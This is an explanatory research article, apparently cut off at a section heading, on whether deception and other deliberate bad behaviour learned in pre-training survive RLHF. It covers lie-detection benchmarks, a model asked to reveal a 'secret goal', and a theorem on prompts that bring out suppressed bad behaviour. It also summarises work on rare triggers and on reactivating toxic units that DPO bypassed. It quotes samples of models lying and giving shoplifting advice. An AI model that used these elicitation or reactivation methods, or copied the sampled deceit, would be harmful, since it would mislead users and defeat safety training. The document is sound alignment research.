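# Deliberate bad behaviour that language models learn in pre-training and keep after RLHF

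## The claim and the training stages behind it

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers build them in stages. During pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Post-training then turns the network into an assistant. Its best-known part is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs, a second network learns their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce outputs that the second network scores highly.

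Pre-training text includes writing in which people lie, manipulate and cheat, and a network that predicts such text well can also produce it. The claim is that some of this bad behaviour survives RLHF and is deliberate, meaning that the model can represent what people want from it but produces something else. If RLHF changed more behaviour with each human judgment, it would seem to remove more of what pre-training left behind and make models safer.

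The idea that models first learn bad behaviour and then have to unlearn it goes back at least to 2023. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, described the standard approach as "learning and then unlearning undesirable behavior". They argued that the unlearning may not work well because large models are quite resistant to forgetting their training data, and this resistance grows with size. They proposed training on human preferences from the start instead. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) repeated the point, citing Korbak's group, in their survey of RLHF's weaknesses, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Neither group was writing specifically about deliberate behaviour. Korbak and colleagues tested for offensive text, leaks of personal information and Python code that breaks a style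 guide, and a model can produce any of these simply because its training text contained many examples of them.

### One prompt through every stage

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a tuned version of its language model GPT-3, is an old but convenient example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave figures for every stage and printed outputs before and after tuning. One of their prompts contains a definition of serendipity as the happy occurrence of events by chance, followed by a request for a sentence that uses the word.

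The base model, which has only been pre-trained, produced a new and wrong definition of serendipity and repeated the request to use the word in a sentence. It then did the same twice more, without ever writing the sentence. The result looks like a vocabulary worksheet. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained that this kind of failure happens because GPT-3 guesses at a pattern, as if the prompt were text on a random web page. On a worksheet, one exercise follows another, so an answer is only one of several likely continuations.

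Supervised fine-tuning comes next. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts. For the serendipity prompt, the contractor wrote a sentence about running into Margaret and meeting Tom. OpenAI then trained the network on about 13,000 prompts paired with such answers. The network's task was still to predict text, but the text now consisted of requests followed by answers.

RLHF begins with the model writing several answers to a prompt and a contractor ranking them. A contractor looking at the serendipity prompt would presumably rank a correct sentence above another definition. Ranking collects many judgments at once, because an ordering of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and an ordering of nine contains 36. OpenAI had contractors rank between four and nine answers per prompt, for about 33,000 prompts.

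Next, a reward model learns to predict those rankings. It reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number $r(x,y)$. For each pair, with $y_w$ the answer the contractor preferred and $y_l$ the other one, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a probability. Two answers with equal scores give a predicted 50% chance that a person prefers either one. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. The fit to human judgment is loose, partly because the judgments are. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and in a separate test reward models predicted the preferences of the people whose labels had trained them with 72.4% accuracy.

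The last step, policy training, uses no human labels. The language model (the "policy" in reinforcement-learning terms) answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from the version it started as. After this training, InstructGPT responds to the serendipity prompt by restating the definition and then telling a story about Lori, who moves to a new city and stumbles on a marketing job. The response is wordier than the contractor's sentence, but it does answer the prompt. Across OpenAI's test prompts, people preferred the largest InstructGPT's outputs to those of the untuned GPT-3 85% of the time.

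This large change came from a small amount of training. Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike reported in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that the tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pre-training. They suggested that it "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had and has only a limited ability to teach new ones. If that is right, the model can probably still deceive after tuning, though tuning can change how often it does.

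Human labour was scarce from the beginning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the same three steps on simulated robots and Atari games, with people comparing video clips of one or two seconds. One aim was to be "economical with user feedback", so people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment and the reward model scored the rest. The experiments with human raters took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time each. The technical term for this is sample efficiency, meaning how much behaviour changes for a given number of feedback samples.

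Training has become more complicated since InstructGPT, and each added method is another possible source of a behaviour. Many developers add midtraining, a shorter round of text prediction on chosen documents, before post-training. Some use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, often follows or accompanies RLHF.

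### What makes bad behaviour deliberate

Suppose three models produce something false or misleading about poverty in the United States. The official poverty rate for 2020 was 11.4%. One model says 8% however the question is worded. Another answers 11.4% to every neutral question but writes 8% in a press statement for a client who wants a low figure. The third praises a user's poor essay on the subject, because the people who rated its answers during RLHF rewarded praise.

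Bad behaviour is deliberate, in the sense the claim needs, when a model can represent what is wanted but produces harmful or dishonest output instead. This does not imply consciousness. The press statement qualifies because the model's other answers show that the correct figure was available. The model that always gives 8% has only made an error, since there is no sign that it represents the correct figure. The flattering model may well represent the essay's faults, but it learned to flatter from RLHF, so the flattery cannot be a remnant of pre-training. Real cases of flattery are harder to classify. Casper and colleagues noted that base models flatter too, that RLHF can amplify the tendency, and that it is unclear how much RLHF contributes.

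So a case has to meet two conditions, one about what the model represents and one about where the behaviour came from, and both are hard to establish. Ouyang and colleagues gave up on the first in 2022. They wrote that measuring honesty would mean comparing an output with the model's "belief", which they could not infer from a black box, so they measured whether statements were true instead.

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) test whether a model is lying without examining its internals. They treat an answer as the model's belief if the model gives it consistently when nothing pushes it toward a falsehood. They ask about a fact three times in neutral terms, add two indirect yes-or-no questions, and separately set a task in which a false statement would serve some purpose. They record a lie if the statement contradicts the belief, but record neither a belief nor a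 lie if the neutral answers disagree with each other. Across 1,500 examples, lying rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, but the method still distinguishes lies from mistakes. Its weakness is that it does not check for intent beyond using scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone.

*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) makes the same distinction using probabilities. Hallucination is the chance of an untrue answer to a plain factual question, $1 - P(\text{truth})$. Lying is the chance of an untrue answer from a model that knows the truth and has been given a reason to hide it, $1 - P(\text{truth} \mid \text{lying intent})$. The relevant measure of deliberate behaviour is the difference between the two, because errors in the model's knowledge affect both.

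Looking inside the network would give more direct evidence that a model represents the truth, but for now its consistent answers are more dependable. Researchers have trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict whether it is lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports tests of eight existing probes, and each failed at least one of three checks for spurious signals. Many failed when the model was playing a character who holds false views. This matters because models learn to play many characters during pre-training on internet text.

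A bad output from a finished model does not show which training stage taught it. In one InstructGPT sample, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The base model continued with a list of similar questions, including how to get away with murder. InstructGPT advised picking a corner that staff do not watch closely, wrapping the food in foil and switching the bar codes. Tuning had made the model more helpful with theft, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute to their own training data, where helpfulness to the user ranked first. The benchmark of Ren and colleagues also tests finished models and does not trace their lies to any stage.

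Comparing a model with its base model helps show whether a behaviour came from pre-training, and controlling the pre-training text helps more. *Echo Chamber* (2025) describes models pre-trained from scratch on known mixtures of datasets, each with a recognisable format. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the models' outputs converged on one dominant pattern, which the researchers could trace back to the mixture. The study examined formats for solving equations rather than lying, and the rewards did not come from human raters, but a similar design could convincingly show that a bad behaviour originated in pre-training.

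### What it means for a behaviour to persist

Persistence can mean that a behaviour occurs as often after RLHF as before, that it becomes rarer without disappearing, or that it remains in only a few situations. InstructGPT showed all three, though nobody established that the behaviours were deliberate. The tuned models did not improve significantly on GPT-3 on two standard tests of social bias. They produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. When the prompt told them to be biased, they reliably produced very toxic text, even if the passage they had to continue was mild.

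An average rate may not show whether a behaviour is rare everywhere or confined to particular contexts. At a rate of 1%, a model may give a bad answer to any prompt one time in a hundred, or it may give a bad answer every time to one prompt in a hundred. Raters will eventually see a behaviour that is spread across all prompts, but they may see very few examples of one that appears only in a rare context. If that context makes up one prompt in 10,000, a set of 33,000 prompts, the size of OpenAI's comparison data, would contain it about three times.

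It also matters when the behaviour is measured, because a low rate right after RLHF may not last through the next round of tuning. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) score methods for removing a behaviour separately on immediate suppression and on durability under further training, since undesired behaviour can re-emerge at any later stage.

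### The argument in four steps

With these terms fixed, the case for cheaper and more effective feedback runs as follows.

1. Pre-training teaches the model some deliberate bad behaviour.
2. RLHF with an affordable number of human labels leaves part of that behaviour in place.
3. More feedback, or better feedback, would remove more of it.
4. Therefore RLHF that learns more from each label makes models safer.

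Step 1 requires the model to have acquired a tendency to produce falsehoods when it represents the truth internally. Lies in the training text are not enough to show this, and neither is the ability to write a liar's lines in a story. Step 2 requires evidence that the same tendency remains after tuning. A finished model that lies under pressure is equally consistent with a tendency kept from pre-training and one that post-training created.

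Step 3 is the most open to objection. It assumes that bad behaviour remains because there were too few labels, but labels can also fail because the people giving them cannot see what is wrong. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked a model's summaries with unlimited time and still missed over half of the critical errors. If raters miss a falsehood, more of the same labels would reward it more consistently. Better feedback might still help, so the "or" in step 3 covers two quite different remedies.

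Step 4 depends on what developers do with the gain in sample efficiency. According to the essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, much of the earlier work on alignment is necessary only if RLHF is prohibitively sample-inefficient, so efficiency matters for safety. But a developer whose method needs half as many labels can make the model safer by collecting the same number as before and removing more bad behaviour, or can collect half as many and get much the same model for less money.

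## Why RLHF reweights pre-trained behaviour instead of erasing it

The mathematics of RLHF suggests that it leaves some bad behaviour in place, as step 2 of the argument requires. In its usual form, RLHF multiplies the probability that the model already gave each answer by a factor that is smaller for answers people dislike. Those answers become rarer, but how often they still appear depends on how common they were before RLHF and how strongly the prompt elicits them.

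### The base model as a mixture of writers

A con artist and an accountant continue a letter about investments in different ways, so a network that predicts text well has to pick up clues about who is writing. One can therefore describe a base model as a mixture of writers. If writers of type $i$ account for a share $w_i$ of the text and produce a passage $y$ with probability $\pi_i(y)$, the model's probability for the passage is

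$$\pi_0(y) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y)$$

After a prompt $x$, each type's share becomes proportional to $w_i\,\pi_i(x)$ by Bayes' rule, so it grows if that type was more likely than the others to write $x$. Suppose con artists write 1 in 100 investment letters. A letter opens by guaranteeing a return of 40% a month, which a con artist is 30 times as likely as an honest adviser to write. The odds that a con artist is writing rise from 1:99 to 30:99, a probability of 23%. A second, equally suspicious sentence raises the probability to 90%. The base model will then usually continue the fraud, even though fraudulent letters were rare in its training text.

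In theory, this description is always possible. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, point out that anyone can split a model's distribution into parts by sorting its training text by source. Whether the description is useful depends on whether models really shift between characters as the context changes. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate this with twenty questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object does not settle on one. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. (A model that keeps hidden notes could avoid this by writing an object down.) Shanahan and colleagues argue that characters work the same way: the model has not chosen one, and a range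 of characters remains possible until the conversation rules some out.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, extend the account to finished assistants. In the persona selection model, pre-training teaches a distribution over characters, including many possible versions of the assistant, some helpful and some manipulative. Each post-training example then raises the weight of the versions that would have given that answer and lowers the weight of the rest. The result is still a distribution, so a conversation can shift it further.

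In one example from Marks and colleagues, someone asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and the start of its reasoning was prefilled with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model then gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training taught the model this goal, and they are surely right that it came from the pre-training text. But the prefilled words supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the example is little evidence of how often the model would hide one without such help.

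### A ready-made stock of deceit

Dearnaley argues in *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* that pre-training makes deceit much easier for RLHF to produce, because a base model has already learned all the components of deceit from many millions of human examples. A liar has to invent something plausible, anticipate what the listener will believe, and keep the false story consistent without losing track of the truth. Training tends to find simple solutions before complicated ones, which would favour honesty if a network had to learn these skills from scratch. But RLHF starts from a network with an "entire library" of such behaviour, so it would only have to connect existing parts.

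Imperfect feedback could lead RLHF to strengthen deceit learned in pre-training. Suppose hurried raters give slightly higher marks to answers that flatter the user. A model that flatters while appearing candid would then score better than a truly candid one, and RLHF would strengthen whatever produced the flattery. Dearnaley thinks a deceitful assistant would be far more likely to reuse what the base model had learned from people than to reinvent deceit from scratch.

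This is plausible, but it doesn't support the claim about persistence, because step 2 requires the tendency to deceive to exist before RLHF. In Dearnaley's scenario, the model learns the skill in pre-training, and faulty rewards then give it the tendency to use that skill. The essay demonstrates only the skill: when Dearnaley asked GPT-3.5 to lie about where the Eiffel Tower is, it said Antarctica. Dearnaley suggests testing the rest by identifying the parts of a base model that are active during deceit and checking whether RLHF makes the model use them less.

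### Whose intention a simulated lie expresses

When a base model continues a con artist's letter, it is unclear whether anything in the model intends to deceive. Shanahan and colleagues hold that a base model has no beliefs or intentions of its own, so it cannot literally lie, though it can play a character who lies.

Shanahan and colleagues think that a model's behaviour can show whether it is playing a liar or making a mistake. A model that is making things up gives a different answer each time someone regenerates the reply, while a model with wrong information gives much the same answer every time. A model playing a liar may also be consistent within one conversation, but it has to adjust its story to the listener. They imagine a model playing a crooked car dealer with two customers, one who knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another who knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer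 has to deceive each customer about the fact that customer doesn't know, so a person who plays both customers in turn can expose the deception. This account concerns base models. They say that the effect of fine-tuning on it is unclear, and that the distinction between the network and its characters may start to break down.

Later work has not settled whether models deceive intentionally. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, objects to language that attributes intentions to models, on the ground that a model has no single identity and can take on many roles. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that whether a falsehood is strategic depends on what the model believes. Those beliefs are hard to establish, because a model's apparent beliefs change easily with context and models readily treat a description of a situation as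 an instruction to play a role. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) adopts an approach from the study of animal behaviour and defines deception by its function rather than by intent, as a misrepresentation that can bring about some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit.

Most of this dispute doesn't affect the claim about RLHF. A character's lie can still be deliberate bad behaviour in the sense defined earlier, though a lie about the Eiffel Tower that the user asked for is not. Shanahan and colleagues themselves remark that someone who had sent real money to a real bank account would take little comfort in knowing that the model was only playing a role.

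What to expect after training depends partly on where an assistant's goal-directed behaviour comes from, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this. At one extreme, the network has goals of its own and plays the assistant only because this serves them. Proponents illustrate this view with a masked monster called a shoggoth. At the other extreme, the network resembles an operating system that runs characters and has no goals at all. If the operating-system view is right, a lie belongs to a character and should appear mainly where the context favours that character. If the shoggoth view is right, lies could appear under any character, and training the assistant to be honest would not change the goals that produce them. Reweighting a mixture of writers fits the operating-system view much better, but Marks and colleagues are unsure how far that view holds.

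### What the training objective favours

The KL penalty is what turns RLHF into reweighting. For a prompt $x$, training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)$$

Here $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y|x)$ is the probability that the model gave to it before RLHF. The first term is the average reward-model score $r(x,y)$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

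$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y|x)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The positive number $\beta$ sets how much reward the model must gain to justify a given amount of divergence.

To find the best possible $\pi$, write both terms as one sum:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}$$

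The denominator would be a probability distribution over answers if it added up to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the optimum is $\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$.

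Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this formula as an application of Bayes' rule, in which the old model is the prior, the exponential of the reward is the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta$ is 1, the optimum is exactly the old model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Their derivation fixes $\beta$ at 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof for any value and notes that the result was already known in research that treats control as inference.

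The exponential is always positive, so any answer that was possible before RLHF remains possible at the optimum, just as finite evidence never reduces a possibility to zero in Bayes' rule. Removing an answer completely would take an infinite penalty, and an ordinary reward model gives only finite scores. Korbak and colleagues consider a case with an infinite penalty, a dialogue system that must never curse. Every text containing a curse gets probability zero, and the other texts keep their relative probabilities.

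A small example gives a sense of the sizes involved. Suppose that every answer to some question is either good or bad, and that all answers of one kind receive the same score. The normalising constant cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{bad})}{\pi^*(\text{good})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{bad})}{\pi_0(\text{good})} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}{\beta}\right)$$

In an example that ignores supervised fine-tuning, the base model gives a bad answer 10% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 9. The reward model scores the good answer 2 points higher, which corresponds to an 88% chance that a person prefers it. With $\beta$ at 0.5, RLHF multiplies the odds of a bad answer by $e^{-2/0.5} = e^{-4}$, or about 0.018. The odds fall to about 0.002, so the tuned model gives a bad answer about 0.2% of the time.

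| Case | Bad answers before RLHF | Reward lead of the good answer | Bad answers at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model recognises the bad answer | 10% | 2 | 0.2% |
| The reward model cannot tell the answers apart | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| The reward model scores the bad answer higher | 10% | −1 | 45% |
| The context multiplies the base odds by 50 | 85% | 2 | 9% |

If the reward model gives the answers the same score, RLHF does not change this behaviour, however long it runs. More labels help only if they train the reward model to score the answers differently. In the last case, the reward model is as good as in the first, and training cuts the odds of the behaviour by the same factor of about 55. But the context has raised those odds by a factor of 50, which nearly cancels the effect of training.

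Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 would cut the recognised bad answer to about one in 4 billion answers, but it would also raise the bad answer that the reward model wrongly favours from 45% to 99.96%. Korbak and colleagues show that with no penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse. In practice, the text becomes less fluent, less varied and more repetitive.

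The formula changes both how common each writer in the mixture is and what each one writes. A writer's new share is proportional to the old share multiplied by the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over that writer's answers. Con artists who tell obvious lies lose most of their share, but those whose lies please the raters may gain share, which is close to what Dearnaley fears.

### Behaviour that training never samples

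The formula gives the optimum for every prompt, but training uses only a sample of prompts and the model's answers to them. An answer that the model never gives during training receives no score. If its prompt comes up, the answer can still become less likely, because probabilities add up to one and other answers may become more likely. If its prompt never comes up, training does not directly lower the answer's probability. The KL penalty does not preserve that probability either, because it is calculated on the same prompts.

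Suppose a model behaves badly only when some trigger is present, and the trigger occurs in 1 prompt in 100,000. The chance that 50,000 randomly sampled prompts all miss it is

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{50{,}000} \approx e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$$

If a trigger appears in one of every 100,000 prompts on average, the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used to train InstructGPT's policy would have a 73% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of including it would require about 300,000 prompts. A single appearance may still achieve little, because the model has to behave badly then and the reward model has to give the answer a low score, though it may never have been trained on a human comparison of that kind.

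Corrections also become less frequent as training succeeds. When 10% of answers are bad, a sample of 10,000 contains about 1,000 that the reward model can score low, but when 0.2% are bad, it contains only about 20.

How often the model behaves badly in a context that training missed depends on how well the training generalises from other contexts. In the table's context that multiplies the odds by 50, the rate of bad behaviour is 9% if the training generalises fully and stays at 85% if it doesn't generalise at all. The behaviour might also fade from disuse. Dearnaley argues that during pre-training, behaviour that gradient descent never reinforces decays as the network's weights are adapted to more useful purposes. But RLHF is very short by comparison, and Korbak's 2023 work on pre-training with preferences found that large models resist forgetting.

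Policy training doesn't need human labels, so a developer can respond to a missed trigger by running more prompts or writing some that resemble likely triggers. More labels are needed only if the reward model then fails to recognise the bad answers.

### How a prompt can bring the behaviour back

Even a very rare behaviour may be easy to bring out on purpose. Wolf and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect. They suppose that some function scores every sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and they make three assumptions about the model:

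- Its distribution over text is a mixture $\alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$ of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part, with $\alpha$ greater than zero.
- After any prompt whatever, the average score of the badly behaved part is at most $\gamma$, a negative number.
- The two parts remain distinguishable. However much text one has already drawn from $P_-$, its next sentence is on average more probable under $P_-$ than under $P_+$, by more than $d$ in the logarithm. (Wolf and colleagues write $\beta$ for this quantity, which has nothing to do with the KL penalty.)

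Then for any $\epsilon$ above zero, however small, there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below $\gamma + \epsilon$. The number of sentences it needs is

$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The proof uses the same arithmetic as the investment letter. Each sentence from the badly behaved part multiplies the odds of that part by about $e^d$, which soon overcomes even a tiny starting share. The letter's factor of 30 corresponds to a $d$ of 3.4. With $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the prompt length is 1.8 sentences for a starting share of 10% and 2.9 for a share of 0.2%. On these numbers, an attacker would need about one more sentence to overcome a reduction as large as the one in the worked example.

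Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B chat, an RLHF-trained model from Meta. Nobody knows how to extract a model's badly behaved part, so they fine-tuned a copy to make disagreeable statements and used it as a stand-in for that part. When they fed the copy's sentences to the original model, it began behaving badly after roughly three, and a standard protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that bad behaviour was about five times as distinguishable in the RLHF model as in its base model. They conjecture that RLHF may make a behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

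The second and third assumptions are strong. Under the second, part of the model behaves badly after every possible prompt, whereas a real con artist tells the truth most of the time. The third fails if a well-behaved model can learn to expect the bad text. An honest person who has read two pages of a fraudulent letter can predict the third page quite well, and a model that does the same could still answer honestly at the end. If the difference between the two parts shrinks as the text grows, the length formula no longer applies, and if it shrinks fast enough, there may be no prompt that brings out the bad behaviour.

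The theorem also concerns prompts designed to elicit bad behaviour, such as several sentences in the voice of a swindler, which few ordinary users write. The proof does not depend on where the badly behaved part of the model came from. The theorem therefore supports only the weakest form of persistence, in which the behaviour survives in particular contexts, and does not show that the behaviour dates from pre-training.

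### How closely real training follows the theory

Real training runs may never reach the optimum, because they end after a limited number of steps and because, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, the network may be unable to represent the optimal distribution. They also say that their account does not yet explain some regularities in RLHF experiments, such as reward rising roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. These limitations give little reason to expect that less of the old behaviour will persist. A run that stops early generally leaves the model closer to where it began, with more of the old behaviour than the formula predicts.

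A better objection is that the KL penalty may be weak, since the worked example shows how much depends on $\beta$. But a low $\beta$ does not necessarily let the model drift far. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), adding an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping the run once the model has drifted a set distance, and PPO has a built-in restraint on each step. It is unclear how strong a penalty the developers of today's largest models use, or whether they use one at all.

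More recent evidence suggests that reweighting alone can achieve most of what the objective allows. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the highest reward any method could obtain at a given KL divergence, then compares existing methods with this limit on safety and summarisation datasets. Best-of-N came close to the limit. In its simplest form, this procedure has the model write N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so it can only select from what the model already produces. This result does not show how close a long PPO run gets to the limit.

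The most serious objection is that training changes behaviour far beyond the examples it uses. Marks and colleagues collect several experiments from 2025 that show this. Models trained to write insecure code also expressed a desire to harm people, but this did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. A model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the 19th century, and gave the number of US states as 38. These results suggest that the models had learned something about the kind of character who would write such answers. If good behaviour spreads in the same way, RLHF on everyday prompts would also reduce dishonesty in contexts the training never covered, and a missed trigger would matter much less than one would expect from the 61% figure.

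Good behaviour learned in training may not spread to every context, however. In another experiment described in *The Persona Selection Model*, a model learned to answer like the good Terminator of the second film. When told that the year was 1984, in which the first film is set, it behaved like the evil one. The training examples had shown only good behaviour, so the evil behaviour came from what the model already knew about the films. Like the other experiments, this one used narrow fine-tuning and no human raters, so it shows only that this can happen.

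More direct evidence comes from a finished assistant in a situation that post-training does not normally cover. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats, without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model treated the request as a fragment of a computer file and continued the file, much as a base model would, so its training as an assistant seems to have had little effect in this case.

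In the second observation, however, post-training had evidently influenced text that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in someone else's voice. A user's message said that a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability problem and a request for help with mass poisoning. The message broke off just before the result. The model completed it with the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. The pattern held across many variants, while the model's base version typically gave each result about half the probability.

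Marks and colleagues conclude that it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning only conditions a predictive model on evidence. They also say that research has not settled whether post-training teaches models anything fundamentally new. In 2025 one group found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pre-training text, which suggests that post-training mostly draws on what models have already learned. Another group found that small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

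They expect much larger post-training runs to allow more behaviour that no pre-trained character explains, although they did not notice their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Heavier post-training could remove more of what the model learned in pre-training, but it could also teach forms of deceit that the pre-training text never contained.

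## What fine-tuning changes inside the network

The reweighting formula gives only the probability of each answer, and very different networks can produce the same probabilities. If RLHF cuts the probability of a bad answer from 10% to 0.2%, it may have removed the mechanism that produces the answer, so the model would have to relearn it. Or it may have bypassed the mechanism, which still works but which the rest of the network now seldom activates. In that case, the behaviour can return if something disturbs the bypass.

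RLHF does not specifically reward removing a bad behaviour from the network. The reward model scores only text, so a network that has lost the behaviour and one that only suppresses it earn the same reward when they produce the same text. The KL penalty favours whichever solution changes the model's other outputs less. Researchers have to look inside the network to find out which solution training produces. They have mostly studied toxic language and refusals, and rarely deceit.

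### How GPT-2 stopped producing toxic text

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 medium, a model from 2019 with 355 million parameters and 24 layers. For each token it reads, the model keeps a list of 1,024 numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from 4,096 units:

$$x \leftarrow x + \sum_{i=1}^{4096} g(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

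Here $x$ is the residual stream. The key vector $k_i$ determines what activates unit $i$, and the unit then adds the value vector $v_i$. The function $g$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into small negative numbers.

To find the value vectors that promote toxic text, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on 561,808 online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe amounts to one direction in the residual stream, and it was 94% accurate on comments it had not been trained on. They then picked the 128 value vectors closest to that direction. Several of these promoted swear words, and one promoted words such as "delusional" and "arrogant". To check that the vectors affect the model's output, they subtracted one of them from the residual stream while the model generated text. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average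 toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Next they trained the model with DPO. For this they generated 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences, each with one ordinary continuation and one steered toward toxicity. Training levelled off after about 6,000 pairs, and toxicity fell to 0.208. Before training, the model completed "You are such a piece of" with an expletive. Afterwards the completion began with "work" and continued in the voice of a long-time fan.

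Fine-tuning barely changed the weights. The cosine similarity between each parameter vector before and after fine-tuning was above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The toxic value vectors were still there, but the model activated them less because small changes to many units in earlier layers added up to an offset that moved the residual stream away from the directions that activate them. Most of the units that contributed were nearly inactive on the prompts studied, which helps explain why the rest of the model's behaviour was preserved.

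High similarity alone is weak evidence that the machinery survived, because the same tiny shifts were enough to halve toxicity. Lee and colleagues found stronger evidence that DPO had bypassed the machinery without removing it. When they adjusted just seven of the toxic units, the toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and the model's text stayed as fluent as before.

The bypass appears to be more spread out in larger models. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. They then set selected units in each untuned model to their post-DPO activations and measured how much of the reduction in toxicity this reproduced.

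| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Untuned, with the 256 most toxic units changed | Untuned, with all four groups of units changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |

The 256 most toxic units accounted for 2.5% to 24% of the effect. The rest came from slight shifts across the whole network, in which a little over half the units moved away from toxicity and the others moved toward it. The four groups in the last column contain the units that moved away. They include units that oppose toxic text, which DPO made more active, as well as units that promote it.

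This corrects the earlier account of where the change happens but supports the claim of a bypass, since the value vectors again had a similarity of 0.99. Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities as "thinly masked" and suspect that a small disturbance anywhere in the network could bring them back.

### Old abilities under a thin wrapper

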